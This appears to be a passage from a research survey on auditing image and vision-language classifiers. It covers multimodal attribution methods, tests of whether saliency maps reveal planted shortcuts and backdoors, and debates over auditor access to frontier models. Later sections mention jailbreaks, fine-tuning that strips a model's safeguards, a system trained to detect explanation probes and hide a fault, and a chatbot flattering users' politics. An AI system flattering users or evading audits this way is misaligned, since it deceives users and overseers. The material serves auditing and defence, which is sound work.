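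For a model with separate branches, the method keeps four tables of relevance. Two record how tokens of the same kind affect one another, and two record effects between words and patches. At the start each token is relevant only to itself, so the first two tables are identity matrices and the other two contain zeros. A self-attention layer then updates the table R for its own tokens:

R ← R + Ā R

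Another rule, for cross-attention, passes relevance between the branches. After the last layer, the user reads the rows for the token the model uses to choose its answer. In VisualBERT, which puts words and patches in one sequence, a single row contains all the scores. In LXMERT, the word scores and patch scores come from different tables, so it is less clear that they share a scale.

Chefer and colleagues tested both models on 10,000 questions by removing tokens in order of relevance. LXMERT kept most of its accuracy after they removed over 80% of its image tokens, starting with the least relevant. But they removed only one kind of token at a time, so the test evaluates the ranking within each modality, not the balance between them.

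This method shows that gradient methods don't have to explain each kind of input in isolation. It still requires white-box access, and it doesn't measure the interaction term, because information can pass from an image patch to a word even if the two contribute separately to the score.

### Separating joint evidence with queries

DIME measures joint effects using only a model's inputs and scores. Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DIME*, split the score into a part that each input contributes separately and an interaction that needs both. They estimate the separate part by mixing images and questions from different examples:

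separate part = average of f over images, with this question + average of f over questions, with this image − average of f over all pairs

The rest of the score is the interaction. Suppose the image evidence and the question evidence are each present in half of the examples. For v × t, the separate part is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, which leaves an interaction of 0.25. For v + t − 1, the separate part is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1, which leaves no interaction. The interaction for v × t was 1 before and is 0.25 here because DIME compares the input with average examples instead of with examples that lack the evidence.

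DIME then runs LIME on each part for each modality, producing four explanations. In one example, LXMERT was asked what a table was made of and answered "glass". The separate explanation for the image highlighted a bottle, a wine glass and the table, all of which suggest glass. The interaction explanation highlighted only the table, which suggests that the model had connected the question to the right object.

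Lyu and colleagues tested DIME on a task with a known answer. They trained a small network on pairs of number lists, where the label depended on the sum of all the numbers plus the lists' dot product. DIME's explanations of each list's separate contribution had correlations of about 0.98 with the true ones, and its explanations of the interaction between the lists had correlations of about 0.95. Plain LIME mixed the two parts, and its scores had correlations of only 0.63 to 0.70 with the true values for either.

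Five people also judged whether LXMERT had relied on the image, the question, their interaction or a mixture in 52 cases. Their average confidence rose from 2.23 out of 5 with LIME to 3.77 with DIME, and a measure of their agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.57. The judges always saw LIME first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing each case a second time, and their agreement doesn't establish that they were right.

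DIME needs a continuous score for each answer, and Lyu's team found that it often failed on a model that returned only its chosen answer. DIME also takes a lot of computation, because its averages over N examples require N² runs of the model, or N³ if there are three kinds of input.

### Shares and pairs

MM-SHAP summarises how much a model relies on text and images. It estimates a Shapley value for every word and patch. Parcalabescu and Frank then drop the signs and add up the values for each modality:

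text share = Σ|φ| over words / Σ|φ| over words and patches

The calculation samples 2p + 1 masked versions of an input with p words and patches, or about 80 for a typical caption. It uses the model's score rather than its accuracy, so it also works when the model's answer is wrong.

The text share was 51.5% for LXMERT on visual questions and 66.7% for a version of the ALBEF model trained on the same task. When LXMERT judged whether captions matched their photographs, its text share fell to 35.5%. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) says earlier research has usually found that vision-language models rely more on language than on visual input. Parcalabescu and Frank's results suggest that the balance depends on both the model and the task.

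A model can have a balanced share without combining its inputs. In the example above, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 for v × t, and 1 and 1 for v + t − 1, so MM-SHAP reports 50% text for both.

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates the interaction term for each pair of image patch and word. It hides random sets of the other patches and words, applies the same four-part formula each time, and averages the results. A positive value means that the patch and the word together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

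A model was asked about the colour of a bottle top in a photograph of a fridge, and it answered "orange" when the top was white. MultiSHAP showed strong positive interactions between the question and colourful objects lower in the fridge. This gives a developer a specific error to investigate, which a measure of the text's share of the contribution could not do.

The amount of computation grows with the number of patches times the number of words. For 49 patches, ten words and 128 random sets, the product is about 63,000. Wang and Wang report that using 128 sets takes 70 seconds per question on a laptop. The method also covers only pairs, so it can miss evidence that requires two patches and a word.

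Its summary figures are harder to interpret than its maps. On ordinary visual questions, positive values averaged 51.5% of total interaction strength. Random noise centred on zero would give about 50%, so this average is weak evidence that the model combined its inputs usefully.

### One linear model for all the inputs

LEMON extends LIME to several kinds of input at once. Qin and colleagues divide an image into superpixels, a text into words and a table into fields. Each random mask hides some units from all the modalities together, and the explainer records the model's score on the masked input. It then fits one linear model to all the records by minimising:

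(1/2N) Σ_i π_i (y_i − β₀ − z_i · β)² + λ(1 − ρ) Σ_m τ_m ‖β_m‖₂ + λρ Σ_j |β_j|

Here y_i is the score for mask i, z_i lists which units are visible, and β holds one coefficient per unit. The weight π_i is larger for masks that hide less. To calculate it, LEMON measures the fraction hidden in each modality separately, so an image with many superpixels doesn't outweigh a short question.

The other two terms form a penalty called the sparse group lasso. ‖β_m‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared coefficients for modality m, and penalising it can set all of those coefficients to zero. The last term can remove single words or regions. λ sets the strength of the penalty, ρ divides it between the two terms, and τ_m adjusts for the size of each modality. The same fit gives the user a ranking of units and a share for each modality.

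Qin's team compared LEMON with DIME and MM-SHAP on visual questions. In the table, a higher deletion score means removing the top-ranked parts changed the model's score more. Stability is the rank correlation between repeated runs.

| Model and method | Deletion score | Stability | Model calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, DIME | 1.279 | 0.920 | 180,857 | 61.3 |
| CLIP, MM-SHAP | 0.757 | 0.716 | 96,030 | 9.8 |
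| CLIP, LEMON | 1.099 | 0.679 | 2,714 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT, DIME | 1.412 | 0.554 | 263,610 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT, MM-SHAP | 0.991 | 0.688 | 103,622 | 30.7 |
| LXMERT, LEMON | 1.373 | 0.602 | 5,126 | 20.6 |

LEMON was slightly less faithful than DIME on both models but needed much less computation. Qin and colleagues report that it makes 35 to 67 times fewer calls than strong baselines and takes 2 to 8 times less time. The range for calls comes from CLIP alone, and on LXMERT, LEMON made about 20 to 51 times fewer calls. The range for time comes from the comparison with DIME, and LEMON was only 1.3 to 1.5 times faster than MM-SHAP.

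For an auditor who pays per query, the reduction in calls matters more than the time saved. But on CLIP the deletion scores varied so much between questions, with standard deviations of 2.5 to 2.9, that the averages are a poor guide to any one explanation. LEMON was also the least stable of the three methods on CLIP, so an auditor should repeat the fit before relying on a particular word or region.

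### What LEMON leaves out

LEMON gives each unit one coefficient and has no term for interactions. If it fits all four rows of the earlier example with equal weights and no penalty, the image and text coefficients are 0.5 each for v × t and 1 each for v + t − 1. Image and text get equal shares in both models, so LEMON puts the inputs on one scale but doesn't show whether they interact. It therefore only partly addresses Qin and colleagues' own objection to separate maps.

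Error in the linear fit can be a sign that the image and text interact. For v × t, the linear model predicts 0.75 when both inputs are present, although the true score is 1, while for v + t − 1 it fits exactly. An auditor could report this error, or add a term for the image and question together and refit the same records. If each input is treated as a whole, either present or absent, four queries are enough to calculate the interaction directly.

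### The chest X-ray test

Qin and colleagues also applied LEMON to CaMCheX, which reads a chest X-ray, clinical notes and vital signs such as heart rate. They compared its image evidence with areas radiologists had marked. Only 24 cases qualified, because the model had to be confident in the finding and the radiologist had to be fairly certain of the marked area.

The eight highest-ranked image regions covered 97.2% of the marked area in the median case. Only 41.2% of their weight fell inside that area, so the explanations usually included the right place but also a lot of the surrounding image. In 23 of the 24 cases, at least one of the eight regions had a tenth or more of its area inside the mark, an easy standard to meet.

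On average, LEMON assigned 68% of the weight to the X-ray, 26% to the notes and 6% to the vital signs. The radiologists marked only the images, so the test can't show whether these shares are right. Like the comparison with where people looked, the test mainly measures plausibility.

In another example, CaMCheX gave a 97.7% probability of edema, a build-up of fluid. The notes contained the word "edema", which had a coefficient of 29.66, compared with 0.18 for the next word. A heat map of the X-ray alone would not have shown this. The auditor could check whether the word produced the answer by deleting it and querying the model again.

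### Models that write their answers

Current vision-language models generate an answer one token at a time, so each new token may depend on the image, the prompt and the words already written. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) presents VTRACE, which traces how all three contribute to a chosen part of the answer. It also describes GLIMPSE, a 2025 method that combines attention and gradients to find evidence in the text as well as the image.

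*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) describes another white-box approach, which passes the internal numbers for each image token through the model's output layer. The logit for a word such as "dog" becomes the score for that token's image patch. This gives a map for each generated word, but covers only the image.

EAGLE, the method in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025), searches for a small set of image regions that gives the chosen words high logits. It then restores the regions one by one. If a word's logit hardly changes, the model probably predicted the word from the text. The paper calls EAGLE a black-box method, but many commercial chatbots don't return the logits it needs.

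Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues measure whether each part of the input pulls a model towards the answer it would give from text alone. For a multiple-choice question, they first record the probabilities p_text that the model gives the options without the image. The value of a set S of words and patches is:

value(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_none) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S)

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. p_none comes from an input with all the words and patches hidden, and p_S comes from one with only S visible. The method calculates Shapley values from this divergence and combines them into one score, which is high when the words move the model towards the text-only answer and the image doesn't move it away.

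They sorted the answers of nine models into ten groups by this score. Accuracy fell from 96% in the lowest group to 15% in the highest. But the benchmark was designed to expose reliance on language. If the text-only answer is usually wrong, staying close to it will lower accuracy. The result supports using the score to find this kind of error, but the score may work less well on ordinary questions.

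The fast version takes two runs of the model and one run of a small trained network, and was 187 times faster than a standard way of estimating Shapley values. It reads the model's internal values from a middle layer, so an outside auditor can't use it. The auditor could still make the underlying comparison by hiding words and image patches in the inputs, if the model's interface returns probabilities for the options, but this would take many more queries.

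If an interface returns only text, an auditor can ask the same question many times with and without the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing the two sets of answers, because a model whose answers don't change is not using the image. The wording of the prompt can affect the answers. When the researchers removed images without mentioning it, the models described details of the missing pictures over 60% of the time on average, and the models answered less accurately when told to guess. An auditor should therefore use the same prompt in both conditions, and could also try a blank or unrelated image.

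## With full access, do the maps help auditors find faults?

An auditor who has the weights, activations and gradients of an ordinary CNN can run Grad-CAM without the problems of access or architecture. Tests with planted faults suggest that the heat maps can help this auditor confirm a suspected fault tied to one part of the image. The maps are much less useful when nobody suspects the fault, or when it isn't tied to a location, as with reliance on colour.

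### The doctor and nurse classifier

In the original Grad-CAM paper, the maps helped find a fault in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but was only 82% accurate at test time. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors.

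The fault came from the training pictures, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Labelling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for 85.5% of these pictures, but for only half of a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job. Selvaraju's team added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network, which then reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

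The maps alone could not have shown that gender was the problem, because a face also shows age, expression and glasses. The team also needed the pattern of errors and the make-up of the training set. Counting errors separately for men and women would have revealed the same fault without a map. But someone would have had to think of gender first, and the maps may have prompted the idea. The paper doesn't compare the team with developers who worked without maps, so it can't show how much the maps helped.

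### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In a stricter test, researchers plant a fault so that they know what the maps should reveal. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one version, a classifier sorted hand X-rays by the child's stage of bone growth, and the team pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children before puberty. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background instead.

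To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to images the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the tagged class. A network counted as sound only if fewer than 10% moved for each of the three signals. They then compared the maps by structural similarity, where 1 means identical maps. They tested the input gradient and three related methods, but not Grad-CAM.

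| Maps compared, hand X-rays | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty and sound networks on clean images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

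When an image contained the tag, the faulty network's maps resembled a map of the tag alone. The sound network's maps did too, though less closely. On dog photographs, the input gradient even scored higher for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). So a bright tag in a heat map doesn't prove that the model relies on the tag. To check, an auditor should remove the tag and see whether the answer changes.

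Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, on clean images, the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. By their rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so three of the four methods gave different-looking maps for faulty and sound networks. But an auditor would need a sound copy of the network to make that comparison, and the difference would not point to a tag that is absent from the picture. With blurred backgrounds, all four methods worked poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

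The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a faulty classifier, the median answer was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible spurious signals. The maps may have made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only when warned participants used concept activation, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user names.

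Grad-CAM found the marked corner in the test in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, but the textbook warns that such tools catch a shortcut "only if you know to check". *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown faults, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of method on that task.

### Twenty-four altered networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested Grad-CAM and other methods on 24 versions of ResNet-50 with known abnormalities. They also trained 12 normal copies that differed only in their random starting points. For each image, they measured how far the abnormal network's map was from the normal networks' maps and divided this by the average distance between the normal maps. They counted the abnormality as detected if this ratio, averaged over 50 ordinary photographs, was higher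 for the abnormal network than for every normal one.

| Abnormality | Networks | Detected by Grad-CAM | Detected by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained on restyled images | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained on images altered to fool it | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Class number printed in the corner of training images | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Trained with blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 |
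| Trained without one class | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A backdoor makes a network give wrong answers when an image contains a hidden trigger. Grad-CAM identified 9 of the 10 backdoored networks in the top three rows, but most of those networks were also noticeably less accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown that something was wrong. It identified only 4 of the other 14.

For the networks trained without one class, a simpler check can work better than the maps. One network, for example, was trained without images of backpacks. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, but its accuracy on backpacks was zero. A table of accuracy by class would reveal this, and an auditor needs only labelled images and the network's predictions to make one.

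Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the maps could pick out the images on which a network behaved abnormally. Grad-CAM scored 95% to 99% for backdoors, where 50% is chance. Part of this success may come from drawing each map for whichever class the network chose. A backdoor trigger changes that choice, so the map changes too. But an auditor who has an image containing the trigger can see the wrong answer without a map.

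For the printed class number, Grad-CAM scored only 53% to 55%, although the number was visible and always in the same corner. Integrated gradients scored 77% to 85% on three of these four networks. Maps therefore reveal a fault more easily when it has a clear location, but Grad-CAM can still miss it.

### Faults without a location

Medical classifiers can learn shortcuts that no person would notice. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists the hospital where a chest X-ray was taken, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, and traces of a patient's age, sex or race. Some of these cues may be spread across the whole image.

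A heat map can make a classifier's reliance on a global property, such as overall brightness, look local. Suppose every cell of the grid adds between 0.20 and 0.21 to the logit. Min-max normalization turns 0.20 into 0 and 0.21 into 1, so the map shows a hot spot even though all the cells contributed almost equally. An auditor who checked the values before normalization would see that they were nearly equal, but that alone would not identify brightness as the cause.

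*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) reports an experiment that added three kinds of shortcut to small pictures of clothing: a coloured square in one corner, a background that matched the type of clothing, and a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcuts were then assigned at random in the test images. When the shortcut had been a strong clue in training, accuracy fell most for the square and the colour cast, so a shortcut with no specific location can do as much harm as one in a corner.

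They measured reliance on each shortcut by testing the networks on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone. If a network got 30% right from the clothing and 80% from the shortcut, its preference for the clothing would be 30 − 80 = −50 percentage points. This test works for a colour cast as well as for a square, but the auditor must already know which cue to isolate.

A model can be faulty even when its map highlights the right region, including when the fault is tied to a particular part of the image. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) describes classifiers whose maps were concentrated on the object but whose answers still depended strongly on the background. One possible reason is that a highlighted cell over the object can also contain information from its surroundings.

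### Reading many maps together

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can search for patterns across thousands of maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into segments and records each segment's average saliency in a table. In its tests, these tables revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the images. This is the best evidence here that maps can uncover a fault nobody suspected, but the shortcut has to fall within a segment that the software can separate from the rest of the image.

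*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) applies SpRAy, a method that groups similar explanations, to skin-lesion images. The groups showed that a classifier used rulers as evidence of melanoma and plasters as evidence of a harmless mole. The researchers also planted a brightness fault in chest X-rays, which was harder to find. Grouping the images by their explanations isolated the affected X-rays, but searching for unusual concepts inside the network did not.

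Without such software, people have to inspect the maps themselves. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that heat maps have exposed visible shortcuts in medical models, but that experts must review large sets of maps by hand. This takes more work when a fault is rare. If a misleading tag appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 100 images has about a 10% chance of including it. The auditor would need about 3,000 images for a 95% chance, and would still have to notice the tag.

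### Chest X-rays

Hospitals might use heat maps to check individual diagnoses as well as to look for general faults. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. One group of radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group provided the human benchmark. A method scored a hit if its hottest point fell inside the outline.

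Grad-CAM on the CNN DenseNet121 was generally the best combination, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% worse than the radiologists'. It did especially badly on small findings and complicated shapes. The classifier was excellent at telling whether a support device, such as a tube, was present, but Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The maps' coarseness may explain some of these misses, because the software stretched a 14 × 14 grid over images about 2,000 pixels wide.

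An auditor cannot tell from a miss what went wrong. Saporta and colleagues point out that the model may have used the wrong evidence, the map may have misrepresented the evidence the model used, or both.

Researchers have also tried to build better maps into the classifier. *Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) replaces the final layers with one that produces a map for each class and averages each map to get that class's logit. On retinal images that clinicians had marked, a version with a penalty on scattered heat generally matched the marks better than Grad-CAM and four other methods. On ResNet-50, the version without the penalty is mathematically equivalent to CAM, so the improvement probably comes from the penalty. Like CAM, which requires retraining, Soft-CAM suits a developer designing a new model better than an auditor examining an existing one.

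### Can a map warn that a diagnosis is wrong?

A map that misses the exact spot might still be useful if it looked different when the model was wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this with DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They trained both models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether a particular finding was present. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false alarms.

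They measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest:

concentration = share of the heat inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

If the chest region fills 60% of the image and holds 90% of the heat, the concentration is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. They compared concentration with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold for reporting a finding. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct report ranks above a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

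| DenseNet-121 tested at | Map concentration | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps were almost useless for spotting false alarms at NIH and Stanford. They helped somewhat in Hanoi, but less than the model's confidence did. Keeping only the more confident half of the reports there reduced the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%.

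Combining map concentration with confidence did not help either. Chapagai and colleagues fitted the combination on NIH data, where reports with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after adjusting for confidence. In Hanoi, such reports were less likely to be wrong, so adding the map made the detector worse. Across both models and all sites, the study's results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011. Refitting with local labels helped find some diseases the models had missed but did not improve detection of false alarms.

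Grad-CAM's arithmetic helps explain this, because DenseNet-121's map before ReLU breaks down the logit by location. A confident false alarm needs strong evidence somewhere in the image, and Chapagai's team found that this evidence usually lay in the chest, as it did for correct reports. They found the same overall result with LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, so the problem is not specific to Grad-CAM.

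The measure is crude, though, because a map that highlights the wrong lung still counts as concentrated. Another way of summarising the maps might better separate right answers from wrong ones. NIH's labels came from automatic searches of written reports, so some of the false alarms there may have been real findings. The results from Stanford and Hanoi are more reliable because panels of radiologists supplied the labels.

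The study also did not test how doctors would use the maps. Chapagai and colleagues cite a 2023 randomized study by Jabbour and others, in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. A plausible map could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map shows where a score came from, but not which property of that region mattered. A hot spot on a skin lesion could reflect its colour, border or texture. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* adds that saliency maps rarely separate the causes of a prediction from features that accompany them. *AI-Based Detection of Osteoporosis on Dental Radiographs* uses Grad-CAM only as an exploratory check and acknowledges that the maps cannot rule out shortcuts.

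A map of one image does not show what the model would do with another, such as an X-ray with a hospital tag. Whoever controls a model can also make its maps misleading. Dembinsky and colleagues found that models with more plausible maps did not reliably behave better.

Heat maps also don't show error rates. A model's maps might highlight the lungs in all patients while the model misses twice as many cases of pneumonia in women as in men. An auditor has to compare the model's answers with correct diagnoses for each group to discover this, which requires no internal access.

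The threshold for reporting a disease can cause a serious fault that no Grad-CAM map would show, because Grad-CAM explains the score before the threshold is applied. Chapagai's team used the same threshold at both sites, and DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of edema cases at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. The model still tended to score patients with edema higher than those without it, so a new threshold could recover many of the missed cases.

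An auditor can test whether a property of an image affects a model's output by changing that property and querying the model again. *RoentMod* edits healthy chest X-rays so that they appear to show a chosen disease. If adding fluid around the lungs also raises a model's score for pneumonia, the model may be treating one as a sign of the other. *RoentMod* compared these score changes with how often radiologists saw both conditions in the edited images, and discarded edits that looked unrealistic or added the wrong disease. It then used saliency maps to check whether the edited area had caused the change in score.

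## What access do auditors get, and what should they get?

Outside auditors of closed AI models have usually only been able to send inputs and read outputs. Company policy and the law determine how much access they get, and both changed in 2026. Anthropic let outside evaluators work in its offices, and new EU rules listed model weights among the things a regulator may demand.

### Deployed systems that are not black boxes

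Suppose a bank answers customers with a chatbot built on another company's model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes a different level of access for each party in a case like this. The model's owner has the weights and the training data. The bank has the logs, the prompts and the documents the chatbot retrieves, but not the weights. A regulator investigating a complaint may start with only the chatbot's answers. Of the three, only the owner could run a method that needs gradients.

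| System and auditor | What the auditor can usually see | Can the auditor run Grad-CAM? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed commercial model, outside academic | Answers, sometimes with probabilities | No |
| Model with published weights, anyone with the hardware | Weights, activations and gradients | Yes, if the architecture suits it |
| Any model, the developer's own team | Everything | Yes, if the architecture suits it |
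| High-risk product in the EU, independent assessor | Documents and data, with parameters as a last resort | Only if the last resort applies |

A company that builds a product on published weights may train the model further, filter its answers or choose its own threshold for reporting a disease. An auditor who downloads the original model sees none of these changes, so it makes sense to query the finished product as well.

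### What evaluators of frontier models were given

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that developers of the most capable models often restrict outside evaluators to querying the models. Evaluators also tend to get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

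The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The lowest allows queries. The middle level adds log-probabilities, activations and some fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Only the highest level gives full gradients. So an auditor at the middle level couldn't run Grad-CAM, but could run Score-CAM, which needs only feature maps and forward passes, on a suitable CNN. Charnock and colleagues think the lowest level already meets the code's standard of "best practice".

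In the same month, Brundage and colleagues wrote that third-party access was still at the developer's discretion. Some developers gave more access later in the year. In October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) describes the arrangement as employee-level access to internal systems.

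METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but readers can't examine that material themselves.

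OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

These arrangements make it less safe to assume that outside auditors see only outputs. But auditors still may not be able to run Grad-CAM on leading models, because an employee's account may not allow its user to compute gradients. More access also doesn't guarantee a better audit, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

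### The case for opening the models

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. The auditor can still miss rare failures, including backdoors and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees a harmless answer can't tell whether the model is safe or a separate filter removed something harmful.

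An auditor who has the weights can use gradients to search for failures more efficiently. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. Estimating an input gradient without the weights takes many queries, which supports their view.

White-box access also allows tests that auditors can't replicate through queries. They can change activations without first finding an input that would produce the change. Fine-tuning can reveal whether a dangerous ability is still present after safety training. In some experiments, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a language model's safeguards.

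Another example is a chatbot that might flatter its users by adjusting its answers to their politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to look for signs of flattery in its conversations. If the auditor can also see the activations, the model's internal numbers, they can train a simple classifier to guess from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, Casper and colleagues say, this is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers to users' politics. It still isn't conclusive, because a better classifier might succeed.

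They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. Researchers who inspected widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had missed. The make-up of the training pictures also confirmed the fault in the doctor and nurse classifier.

Explanations are a weaker part of the argument for white-box access. Casper and colleagues say that query-based explanations are frequently misleading and that white-box access also lets auditors use gradient methods. But RISE, which needs only query access, beat Grad-CAM on all four faithfulness measures in its original tests, so internal access doesn't automatically produce a better explanation of an image classifier.

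The argument for giving auditors a system's code and weights is stronger when it concerns deception. A dishonest developer could train a system to recognise the masked images that RISE and LIME use and respond to them differently, so that the resulting map hides a fault. Inspecting the code and weights might reveal this. An auditor without them could reduce the risk by making realistic edits to images, such as removing a hospital tag and filling in the background behind it.

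Casper and colleagues also worry that weak audits could become the norm. Developers have reasons to limit access, since an audit may reveal faults that damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. While lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. If regulators accept black-box audits now, companies may later treat that level of access as the standard, and the public may trust systems that nobody has examined closely.

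### The case for black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur ask what access an auditor needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model's structure and the finished model. Developers can use the same data or the same structure to train models that behave very differently, so an auditor can't predict what the finished model will do from either one.

Information about training can still reveal bad decisions. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor reviewing the training procedure might have questioned this weighting earlier, but would have needed the finished system to measure how it affected what people saw.

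Cen and Alur therefore conclude that auditors should always be able to query the trained model. Black-box access reveals little about a company's technology, and it lets auditors test a model before release, on situations that haven't yet arisen, and repeat the same test on different models. Cen and Alur add that AI systems suit this kind of test better than people do, because a recruiter who knows about an audit can hide a prejudice, while a company's software will give the auditor the same answers it gives everyone else. That is true only if the company supplies the system it actually uses, and Cen and Alur acknowledge that auditors need protection against manipulation.

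They also list what queries can't reveal, including what a developer intended and whether the developer followed good practice. A failed test may not show how to correct the fault. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide when an auditor needs more access. The auditor states a requirement, decides whether to presume the system meets it, and works out what evidence would overturn that presumption.

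New York City's Local Law 144 shows why the presumption matters. The law took effect in 2023 and requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Its rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify what the auditor should presume.

Suppose a rule allows the selection rates for men and women to differ by up to 5 percentage points. An auditor submits 1,000 applications from each group, and the tool selects 30% of the men and 24% of the women. The gap is 6 points, with a standard error of about 2, which is too uncertain to establish whether the tool complies. The tool therefore passes if the auditor presumes that it complies and fails if the auditor presumes that it doesn't.

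With 100,000 applications from each group and the same selection rates, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points. A true gap of 5 points or less would then be very unlikely. More queries are enough to answer the question in this case, and access to the weights would add nothing. Where queries can't answer it, a presumption against the company gives it a reason to offer the auditor more access.

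### What the dispute means for Grad-CAM

The two positions overlap. Cen and Alur say that black-box access isn't sufficient in every context, and Casper and colleagues say that even white-box access doesn't guarantee a rigorous audit. They differ mainly over what access auditors should get by default. For Casper and colleagues, an auditor's inability to run Grad-CAM is one more reason to grant white-box access. Under Cen and Alur's approach, the auditor would first check whether another method can answer the question.

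For many questions about image classifiers, another method can, as with the hospital tag. The best reasons for opening a model involve other tests.

| Question | Access that helps most |
|---|---|
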